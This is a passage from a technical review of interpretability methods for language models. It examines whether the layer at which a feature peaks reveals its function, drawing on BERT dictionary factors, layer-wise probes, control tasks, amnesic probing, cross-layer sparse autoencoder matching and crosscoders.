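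LIME can't show whether factor 297 detects repetition or just responds a little to each copy of a phrase and adds the responses up. Either kind of factor would get positive weights on both copies, because LIME's linear model has no term for the combination. A better test would be to replace the earlier copy with a different phrase of the same kind and see whether the factor's coefficient drops. The study has no such edited text for factor 297, and some of the factor's examples are weak. In two plot summaries, the most obvious repetition is of the characters' names, which recur in almost any plot summary.

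### Two shapes for three classes

Yun and colleagues write in their appendix that the location of a factor's peak can classify it as low-, mid- or high-level. But they concede in the main text that mid-level and high-level curves look alike, so they sorted those factors by hand, using the top examples and LIME. The appendix plots sixteen low-level curves and sixteen mid-level ones, but no high-level ones.

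The curves therefore separated early peaks from late ones. The researchers drew the distinction between sentence patterns and long-range tracking from their own reading, and that distinction is half of what people later took from the study. credwood suggests that training separate dictionaries on the stream before and after each attention block might provide an automatic rule for drawing it, since information from distant text has to come in through attention.

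Some of the manual classifications are also odd. Yun and colleagues classify factors for the possessive "'s" and the past tense as sentence-level patterns, although each can usually be recognised from a word or two. They classify factors for war and music production as long-range dependencies. But a single word such as "battalion" is strong evidence that a passage is about war, so a topic factor may not need to connect distant parts of the text.

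*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) still repeats the simple version of the claim, citing the BERT study for the rule that word-sense features peak early while sentence-level and long-range features grow with depth. Its examples are two features from the small model Pythia-160M, one for visual media terms, which weakens with depth, and one for expressions of time, which peaks late. Neither fits its class well, because visual media terms need not be ambiguous and an expression of time may be only a few words long, like the spans of years that factor 193 picks out at layer 4.

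Shi and colleagues also trained a dictionary with a router, a component that selects one layer to read for each input. On a small Llama model, the router gave the most weight to the shallowest and deepest available layers, and they describe this as consistent with the BERT results. The weights show that both ends were useful for reconstruction, but not which kinds of feature came from which end. They also report that the distribution of weights changes with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

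### One direction, several meanings

Using one direction for all layers makes curves easy to draw, but the examples above show the same direction responding to different things at different depths. Factor 13's score at layer 6 measures its response to film credits. Joining that score to the one at layer 10 gives a smooth curve, but the curve doesn't track a single pattern across those layers.

The sparsity penalty can also exaggerate a change of direction. Suppose the model represents a property with strength 10, along φ at layer 4 and along ψ at layer 8, and the cosine between φ and ψ is 0.8. A plain dot product with φ would fall from 10 to 8. But if the dictionary has a factor for each direction, sparse coding uses only ψ at layer 8, and the coefficient of φ falls to zero. The two curves would then show an early factor and a late one, although the property never weakened.

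There is another reason coefficients at different layers may not be comparable. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models (2023)* applied sparse coding to all layers of four small BERT models. The starting vectors were the sparsest, and sparsity generally fell with depth before rising again in the last layers. When a vector is less sparse, more features contribute to it, so each coefficient tends to be smaller. If four features at right angles contribute equally to a vector of length 10, each has a coefficient of 5, but with sixteen features each has only 2.5. This trend in sparsity could make many factors dip in the middle of the network, but it would not explain why some peak early and others late, so that difference probably reflects something about the factors.

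### Examples without a baseline

Yun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and built a website where readers can browse more factors. This makes the selection easier to check, but readers still see the layer and the top examples together. In the appendix, the examples of low-level factors come from layer 4 and the rest from layer 10. The high-level examples also have longer passages and include LIME weights. A reader who finds the high-level factors more abstract may be responding partly to the presentation.

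People also find patterns in top examples easily. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of the same version of BERT. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, and did the same for random directions. Annotators read these sets mixed with sets of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences.

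The patterns also changed with the dataset. The sentences that most activated one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and accounts of dated events in another. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common.

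These figures don't apply directly to the dictionary study. Its factors are directions learned in training to describe BERT's vectors sparsely, and it examined single tokens, in some cases 200 per layer. But the examples appear to come from one kind of text, encyclopedia articles, and the study didn't compare its factors with random directions. The labels for factors 30 and 35, which it tested in other ways, are better supported than those based on examples alone.

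All of this concerns the input role, since Yun and colleagues never altered a factor inside BERT to see what changed. Dictionary research soon added this step. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* describes each feature it examines by the tokens that activate it, the change in the model's output when the researchers ablate it, and the earlier features that cause it to activate.

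### A blind test

In a fair test, researchers would predict each factor's function from its curve alone and compare the predictions with labels from people who had not seen the curve. They could start by drawing 400 factors at random from those active often enough to judge, so that clear examples are not overrepresented.

Annotators would then read examples for each factor from several layers, in random order, without knowing the layer and with the same amount of context for each example. As in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, some sets of examples should come from random directions and some from random text, to show how often annotators find meaningless patterns. Using several sources of text would reveal labels that hold only for encyclopedia articles.

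A language model could do some of the reading. Shi and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o sort 100 features into low-level, high-level and undiscernible, with nearly identical percentages in each category. But matching percentages are weak evidence of agreement, because two judges could each call 60 of the 100 features low-level and still agree on only 20 of the 100. Anyone running the test would need to report agreement feature by feature.

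Testing the factors on edited text would make their labels more objective. The coefficient of a word-sense factor should change when the same word appears in a different sense. The coefficient of a sentence-pattern factor should stay about the same when the words change but the structure doesn't. The coefficient of a long-range factor should change when the researchers replace only the text more than, say, 30 tokens away. Some factors will meet more than one of these criteria or none, and the test should allow for both.

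The researchers would have to fix the rule for reading the curves before anyone sees the labels used to test it. The BERT study has a rule only for separating early from late, so they would need to fit a three-way rule to the whole curves of half the factors and test it on the other 200. Overall accuracy would be misleading. Suppose that half of the test factors distinguish word senses, 35 per cent respond to sentence patterns and 15 per cent to long-range ones. A rule that separated early from late perfectly, but called every late factor a sentence pattern, would be right 85 per cent of the time without identifying a single long-range factor. The score should therefore be the average of the success rates for the three classes, which would be 67 per cent in this example. With only 30 long-range factors in the test half, a 50 per cent success rate for that class would have a margin of error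 of about 18 points, so it would be worth labelling more of them.

The curve should also have to predict a factor's function better than a simpler measure, such as the number of different words that activate the factor. The crucial test is factors for words with only one sense. If they peak as early as factors like "left", the curve is detecting whether a factor is tied to a particular word, and counting words would show that equally well.

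Success on these labels would show that a curve predicts what activates a factor. To test whether it also predicts what the factor is for, the researchers would need a second set of labels. They would have to delete each factor and measure whether BERT gets worse at predicting words that depend on the sense of an ambiguous word, or at filling gaps in repeated text.

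## Probes trained at every layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict known labels, such as each word's part of speech. The training doesn't change the model. A linear probe computes a score w·h(ℓ) + b for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Training a separate probe at each layer and plotting accuracy against depth gives the supervised counterpart of a strength curve. Researchers were using such plots to infer which layers handle which kinds of linguistic processing two years before the dictionary study of BERT.

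Even for the same property, probe curves tend to stay high at layers where curves of relative strength fall. Dilution lowers relative strength, but a probe trained at the later layer can compensate with larger weights. It can also detect a feature that has rotated into a new direction.

### The classical pipeline

Traditional language software often analysed text in stages: parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then named entities, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow this sequence. For each task, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of all the layers,

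γ · (s(0)·h(0) + s(1)·h(1) + … + s(L)·h(L))

where training sets the weights s along with the probe. The weights are positive and add up to one, and γ rescales the result. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

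(1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L))

Tenney and colleagues reported that the tasks appear in the traditional order, from part of speech in the lower layers to coreference in the higher ones. But the tasks' depths differed considerably between the two measures. In the 24-layer BERT, they found the largest improvements in layers 1 to 7 and the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. A probe on the starting vectors alone also got about 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags right, so many examples need little depth.

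The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. One example is "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". By layer 2 or 3, the probes had settled on "toronto" as the thing smoked, but their label for it changed from a place to an organisation, the team, only between layers 3 and 7. Tenney and colleagues take such cases as evidence that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions.

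Despite these qualifications, *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still presents as established the general claim that lower layers are better for word-level syntax and higher ones for sentence-level syntax and meaning.

### Is there an order?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the order statistically. Across the eight tasks, position in the pipeline correlated only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). It correlated very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933), but they argue that the expected layer doesn't measure location. For every task, the largest single improvement came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1. The tasks differ mainly in how widely the remaining improvements are spread across layers.

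A task can have a higher expected layer than another because its improvement is more spread out, even if both peak at the same layer. Suppose one task gets 80 per cent of its improvement at layer 1 and another gets 40 per cent there, with the rest of each spread evenly across all 24 layers. Both peak at layer 1, but their expected layers are 3.3 and 7.9.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had trained probes on single layers of the 12-layer BERT and concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, did best at layers 3 and 4. But all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. Some peaks were slight. For example, accuracy on verb tense differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers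 6 and 11.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that computes separate layer weights for each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starting points. The rank correlation between a task's top layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The top layer also changed with the sentence and the starting point. The results still support a distinction between surface properties and everything else, much like the split between early and late peaks in the dictionary curves.

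Distance in the text may also explain the apparent order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the earlier findings on the 12-layer BERT, then grouped the examples by the number of tokens they span. Within each length range, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than named entities. But relations spanning nine or more tokens had a higher expected layer than entities spanning three to five. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

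For coreference, semantic roles and two other tasks, the expected layer rose when longer examples were included. This somewhat supports the idea that late layers matter more for long-range patterns. But it also means that a late peak for coreference may reflect the distances in a particular dataset, because its expected layer is earlier when the expressions are close together.

The layers that probes weight most heavily also vary between models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that mixing weights peak earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT.

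### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is trained on labels, so it can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading information the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

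Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with recurrent rather than transformer layers. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 per cent on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on real tags, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

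Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy on real tags was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes there use it to guess the part of speech. In support of this, a linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. A peak in an early layer may therefore come from the probe's access to the word itself, which could also explain the early peaks of BERT's word-sense factors.

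Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same tag in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored a high 74.5 per cent on random tags, although it had appeared highly selective in the study's other tests. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect, but does not prove, that a probe has learned the task by itself.

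Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed in activation patching. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat this control.

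### Removing what the probe finds

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by deleting the probed property from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

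The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, where the activations have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
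| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can extract but the model doesn't need at that depth. Probes identified them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for guessing, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has already used this information in earlier layers. Consistent with this, when they hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, prediction worsened most at layers 5 to 7, in the middle of the network.

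Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085 (p = 0.871), but this figure doesn't account for the random control. Removing almost any 738 of 768 directions would ruin word prediction, so most of the loss for grammatical relations has little to do with grammar. Counting only the loss beyond that caused by random removal raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still indistinguishable from zero with six properties. The results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property, but they are too few to show that accuracy and use are unrelated.

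In the layer-by-layer results, probe accuracy did not identify the layers where removing part of speech did the most damage, whether the words were visible or hidden. With the words visible, probes could read coarse part of speech at every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy. Removing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 41 percentage points, although the pipeline account places part of speech earliest. With the words hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only in the later layers.

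Removal has its own bias because later layers can rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed visible words' part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 after removal in the second part of the network. Early layers may therefore matter more than the word-prediction results suggest. The method also removes anything correlated with the property and misses information that only a non-linear classifier could recover.

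### Current decoder models

BERT reads text in both directions, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict each token from the preceding text. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies of syntax, found no significant difference in reported probe accuracy between the two kinds of model. Accuracy depended more on the property being probed, and was higher for part of speech than for argument structure. The height of a curve therefore partly reflects how easy its label is to predict.

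The most extensive recent test, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, covered 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including decoders and BERT-like encoders. Their main probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. To reduce the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its later activations. Accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. This agrees with the older finding that grammatical structure becomes easy to extract well before the end.

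Agarwal and colleagues then compared each model's best probe score with how often it preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The probe score explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. They also checked whether the probe had found the grammatical link that each sentence pair depended on, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40 to 60 per cent of pairs. These comparisons show that a higher best probe score is a poor sign of better grammatical behaviour, but they don't test whether a model uses grammar at the layer where the probe scores best.

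Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probe accuracy with the models' own answers on the same decisions. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who will leave, although Mary is nearer to "leave". On questions about such sentences, the smallest Qwen3 chat model was right 25 per cent of the time, while the best probe reached 90 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter version, which had to choose between paraphrases, was right 58 per cent of the time, while the best probe reached 100 per cent. Probe accuracy in the Qwen3 models stayed high through the final layers, so the information had not disappeared before the output.

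These gaps are probably too large to be noise, but their exact size is uncertain. The benchmark has only 48 items, half of them of the difficult kind, and Lu and colleagues reported the best result over all layers and several choices of input. Unlike the model, the probe was also trained on the correct answers, so it could have learned that "promised" goes with the first noun.

Lu and colleagues also applied the model's own output matrix to intermediate layers. In chat-tuned models, the answer became readable with this matrix about ten layers later than with a probe. Their activation patching experiments offer preliminary evidence that this gap is causal. If it is, probe accuracy peaks well before the layer where the information can affect the output.

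Other recent work supports a weaker version of the old division of labour. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that linear methods can partly separate syntax from meaning in a model's activations, but says it is an open question what kind of linguistic processing deep layers perform.

### Extraction as a limit on use

A probe's failure can be more informative than its success because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model can't use information that its activations don't contain. A linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be present in a non-linear form or at another token position. But if stronger probes also fail, the model probably isn't using the property at that layer.

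The layer where a probe first succeeds is more useful evidence than the layer where it is most accurate. For example, probes might fail to recover the sense of "left" at its own position before layer 4, even with non-linear classifiers, and then beat a control for word identity from layer 4 onwards. In that case, the model probably doesn't act on the sense at that position before layer 4. It might use the sense at layer 5, at layer 11 or never, and the probe's accuracy could be the same in all three cases.

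## Features followed from layer to layer with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe can follow a property through a network only if a researcher has labelled it. Sparse dictionaries don't need labels, but they make it harder to tell whether features at two layers are the same. With a separate sparse autoencoder at each layer, every trajectory depends on how researchers pair features across layers. If a feature seems to appear at layer 6 and vanish at layer 9, the model may have created and then dropped it, or the pairing method may have failed to match it across layers.

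### Matching by activity

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) paired features in adjacent layers by when they are active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, recorded the activations of 24,576 features at each of its 12 layers, and calculated the correlation between each feature and every feature in the next layer. A feature "passes through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95, and otherwise it counts as having disappeared. A feature with no such partner in the previous layer counts as new.

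Some features lasted for several layers. A feature for the word "panic", for example, had a match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 per cent did in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build features for later use and that the model then drops them from the residual stream. If so, most trajectories would be only a layer or two long.

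However, a correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict. Suppose two features are rare, each has a constant strength whenever it is active, and the later one is active on only some of the earlier one's tokens. Their correlation is then roughly the square root of the share of the earlier feature's tokens that the later one covers. If the later feature covers 90 per cent of them, the correlation is about 0.949, just below the threshold. If a feature splits evenly into two, each half has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, so the method would record one disappearance and two appearances, even though the model may have lost no information.

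Balcells and colleagues found related features that become more specialised in later layers. A feature at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. In another pair, the layer 8 feature responds to long number sequences and the layer 9 feature to phone numbers, with a correlation of 0.82 between them.

The researchers chose the threshold by an informal experiment. They looked at pairs of features with similar correlations, judged from written descriptions whether the two had the same meaning, and raised or lowered the threshold accordingly. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and some were wrong. For example, it described a feature for the word "pad" as one for padding and cushioning. The threshold may still be a sensible cutoff between identical and similar features, but the turnover rate counts a slight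 narrowing of a feature's meaning the same as the feature's complete disappearance.

The next layer's autoencoder might also have failed to learn a feature that was still in the stream. In that case, the part of the stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct should point partly along the feature's old direction. Balcells and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, which makes a simple gap in the autoencoder's dictionary unlikely. But the check would miss a feature that the model had rotated into a new direction, or one that the next autoencoder described accurately as a sum of narrower features, leaving nothing unreconstructed. Balcells and colleagues themselves suggest that the vanished features may have split or merged.

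### Matching by direction

Researchers can also pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions, using only the dictionaries' weights. Balcells and colleagues got unpromising early results from this method and warned that the model may gradually reorganise its directions from layer to layer. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* reports more success with it on Gemma 2 2B.

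The feature-flow researchers started from a feature in the stream after a given layer. They found its closest match in each of three other dictionaries, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention block's output and the MLP block's output. The three cosines suggest where the feature came from:

- If only the match in the earlier stream is close, the layer probably passed the feature on ("translated").
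- If a match in a block's output is close as well, the block probably modified or reinforced it ("processed").
- If only a match in a block's output is close, the layer probably created it ("newborn").

Some features have no close match anywhere, and the method can't explain them.

To test this scheme, the researchers recorded which of the matches were active on the same token as the feature. From about layer 16, a growing share of features had an active match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18, the share with an active match only in the MLP output fell. Late layers in Gemma therefore appear to create fewer new features, whereas in GPT-2 Small turnover was highest in the late layers.

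The two models may really differ, but the counting rules could also explain much of the contrast. The feature-flow method counts the closest feature as a predecessor if it is active on the same token, and several features can share one predecessor. It would probably treat the general "evidence" feature as the predecessor of the court-evidence feature, which would be new under the 0.95 rule. The feature-flow study also counts a feature each time it is active on a sampled token, so common features dominate. Balcells and colleagues count every feature once, however rare it is. A model with a few common features that persist and many rare ones that change could produce both results.

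The feature-flow researchers also tested whether the matches were causal. On 35 web texts, they removed a predecessor's contribution from the activations at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether its successor switched off. Removing the closest match switched off the successor much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing only one had less effect. Predecessors in the residual stream had more influence than those in the blocks' outputs.

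These results show that the matches are more than geometric coincidence, but part of the effect follows from addition in the residual stream. Suppose the predecessor has a strength of 10 and its direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction that the successor's encoder reads. Removing the predecessor lowers the successor's reading by 9, even if neither block in that layer responds to it, because the stream would have carried it forward anyway. The test therefore confirms that the two dictionary entries describe largely the same component, but not that the model used that component at that layer.

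Balcells and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small. On average, deleting a feature had a larger effect on the next-layer features that were more highly correlated with it, but the relationship was weak. This may be partly because they deleted one feature at a time. If two features can each activate the same feature in the next layer, deleting only one of them may change nothing.

### Turnover in the model or in the dictionaries

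Using a single dictionary for all layers removes the need to match features between layers. When Lawson and colleagues trained one, they still found that features switched on and off across layers, and were often active at only one layer for a given token. Errors in matching features between separate dictionaries can't explain this. But a single dictionary is more sensitive to rotation than separate ones. Each of its features has one fixed direction, so if the model rotates a representation slightly from one layer to the next, the activation can pass from one feature to another.

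Their results also separate two sources of variance in the layers at which features are active. Features have different average depths, and the same feature is active at different layers on different tokens. The second source accounted for 54 to 88 per cent of the total variance in the models they compared, and its share tended to be higher in larger models. This is a problem for any method that infers function from depth, because "the layer" of a typical feature is an average over a wide range.

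*Mechanistic Permutability* found that the quality of matches depends on how sparse the autoencoders are. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) show that it also depends on what the dictionaries are trained to predict. They trained each layer's dictionary so that its features predict which features are active at the next layer, working backwards from the end of the network. They then measured how strongly each feature's output direction connects to the input directions of the next layer's features, and what share of the total strength comes from the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 Small, this share was 21 per cent for ordinary sparse autoencoders, 35 per cent for crosscoders and 50 per cent for their method.

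The language model was the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the dictionaries. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because a control with the same training schedule but the usual reconstruction target scored far lower. So some of the discontinuity between ordinary dictionaries probably comes from training them independently.

The new method could also exaggerate continuity because it rewards features with predictable successors, and so may favour features that persist over features that the model transforms. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overlaps with the training objective, and give more weight to interventions. Across eight models, deleting the new method's most active features changed the output somewhat more than deleting those of the strongest competing method, which suggests that the dictionaries didn't gain continuity by learning features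 irrelevant to the output.

Even in these dictionaries, some features change between layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. But a feature for speech splits into one for the content and one for the attribution, and a feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor. Such changes are more likely to be real because the training discouraged them. Applying the 0.95 rule to dictionaries of this kind would show how much of the turnover seen in GPT-2 Small remains.

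### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has one set of features for all layers, so features don't need to be matched between layers. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a hypothetical model that carries two features through five layers and combines them into a third feature at the middle layer. A crosscoder would ideally need three entries, while separate autoencoders would need 13 because they need a copy of each feature at every layer where it is present.

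Each crosscoder feature has an encoder vector e(ℓ) and a decoder vector d(ℓ) for every layer ℓ. Its activation on a token is

f = ReLU(e(1)·h(1) + e(2)·h(2) + … + e(L)·h(L) + b)

where b is a constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then approximates the stream at each layer by adding up its features' contributions there:

ĥ(ℓ) = f₁d₁(ℓ) + f₂d₂(ℓ) + … + fₘdₘ(ℓ) + c(ℓ)

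where c(ℓ) is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error ‖h(ℓ) − ĥ(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

f · (‖d(1)‖ + ‖d(2)‖ + … + ‖d(L)‖)

so a feature costs more if it is strongly active or has long decoder vectors. The lengths ‖d(1)‖ to ‖d(L)‖ are its decoder norm profile.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for their 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. They conclude that the layers share a lot of redundant structure, which the crosscoder can describe once. This is further evidence that many features in neighbouring autoencoders are near-copies, and that high turnover rates partly reflect how researchers count features.

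In another experiment, each feature was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window widened from one layer to the whole network, with no particular width standing out. Features in this model therefore don't seem to persist for a typical number of layers. Their norm profiles also vary widely, from features confined to a few layers to features with substantial norms in almost all of them.

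### Why a profile rises and falls gradually

Lindsey and colleagues considered whether gradual rises are evidence of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly. This is plausible in a residual network because two consecutive layers both read from the stream and add to it, so they work almost in parallel, and a model could split a one-step computation between them. Lindsey and colleagues left the question open because amplification by later layers would produce the same gradual rise.

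The crosscoder's training suggests two further explanations. First, a feature's activation depends on all layers at once, including late ones, while its decoder vector at each layer adapts to whatever is usually in the residual stream when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on "left" as a verb, and the model first distinguishes the verb at layer 4. At layer 1, the stream at those tokens already contains the identity of the word "left", which helps predict what the crosscoder has to reconstruct. The feature may therefore have a sizeable decoder vector at layer 1, so its profile can start to rise before the model has computed the property the feature is named after.

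The other explanation is that dilution alone can make a profile decline after its peak. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training so that every layer would count about equally. As a result, a profile measures something close to relative strength.

The sparsity penalty used by Lindsey and colleagues can also affect the shape of a feature's decoder norms across layers. Suppose one feature has a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers, and another has a norm of 2 at a single layer. The total squared length is 4 for both, but at equal activation the penalty is twice as large for the feature that covers four layers. The penalty therefore tends to shorten weak tails and sharpen peaks. Lindsey and colleagues note that a penalty based on the combined length of all the decoder vectors would be the same for both features, but they recommend it only where finding layer-specific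 features is unimportant.

### One shape for every token

At layer ℓ, a feature contributes f·d(ℓ), which has length f·‖d(ℓ)‖. The activation f changes from token to token but is the same at every layer, and the norm changes from layer to layer but is the same for every token. The ratio between a feature's strength at two layers is therefore

f·‖d(ℓ₁)‖ / f·‖d(ℓ₂)‖ = ‖d(ℓ₁)‖ / ‖d(ℓ₂)‖

and doesn't depend on the text. For example, if the norms at layers 4, 8 and 12 are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, the contributions are 1.2, 3 and 1.5 on a token with an activation of 3, and 3.2, 8 and 4 on one with an activation of 8. The peak is at layer 8 both times, and the contribution at layer 12 is always half as large.

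A single crosscoder feature can't show a fade whose timing depends on context. Suppose a model keeps the sense of "left" until it has worked out who departed, and then erases it. The erasure might happen at layer 6 in a short sentence and at layer 12 in a complicated one. The crosscoder could use separate features for the early and late fades, or one feature with an average profile, which would make the sense appear to decline gradually even though it ends abruptly in each sentence.

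Averaging can also hide peaks. If a property has a strength of 10 at layer 4 on half of the tokens and 10 at layer 8 on the rest, the single profile with the smallest squared error has 5 at both layers, which is wrong for every token. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that the layer where a feature is active often varies between tokens, so this may be a common problem. They considered a joint design similar to a crosscoder but rejected it, partly because it wouldn't let them plot a feature's activation across layers.

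Splitting a feature in two would preserve the difference between contexts, but each new feature would still have a fixed profile. A researcher would have to notice that the two represent the same property and then compare the contexts where each is active. That brings back part of the matching problem that crosscoders are meant to avoid.

### Decoder norms and actual dependence

A long decoder vector at a layer means that the crosscoder uses the feature to reconstruct that layer. It doesn't mean that the crosscoder looks at that layer to decide whether the feature is active. Demou and colleagues measured the two separately. If N(ℓ) is the feature's decoder norm at layer ℓ, its norm coherence is

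(N(1) + N(2) + … + N(L)) / (the largest N)

For functional coherence, they replaced the crosscoder's input from one layer with zeros and measured the proportional change in the feature's activation, averaged over a large sample of text. If S(ℓ) is the average change when layer ℓ is missing, functional coherence is

(S(1) + S(2) + … + S(L)) / (the largest S)

Both measures run from 1 to L.

A hypothetical feature in a four-layer crosscoder has an activation of 10 on one token. The layers contribute 0.5, 8, 1 and 0.5 to that activation, and the feature stays active if any one layer's contribution is removed.

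| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum divided by largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Change when the layer is missing | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

By its norms, the feature belongs to all four layers. By its activation, it belongs almost entirely to layer 2.

The crosscoder for Pythia-410M has the same kind of gap, with averages above 7 and about 2. When a profile's norm coherence is 7 out of 8, the norms outside the peak layer average 86 per cent of the peak norm. The profile is therefore almost flat, and its peak layer carries little information.

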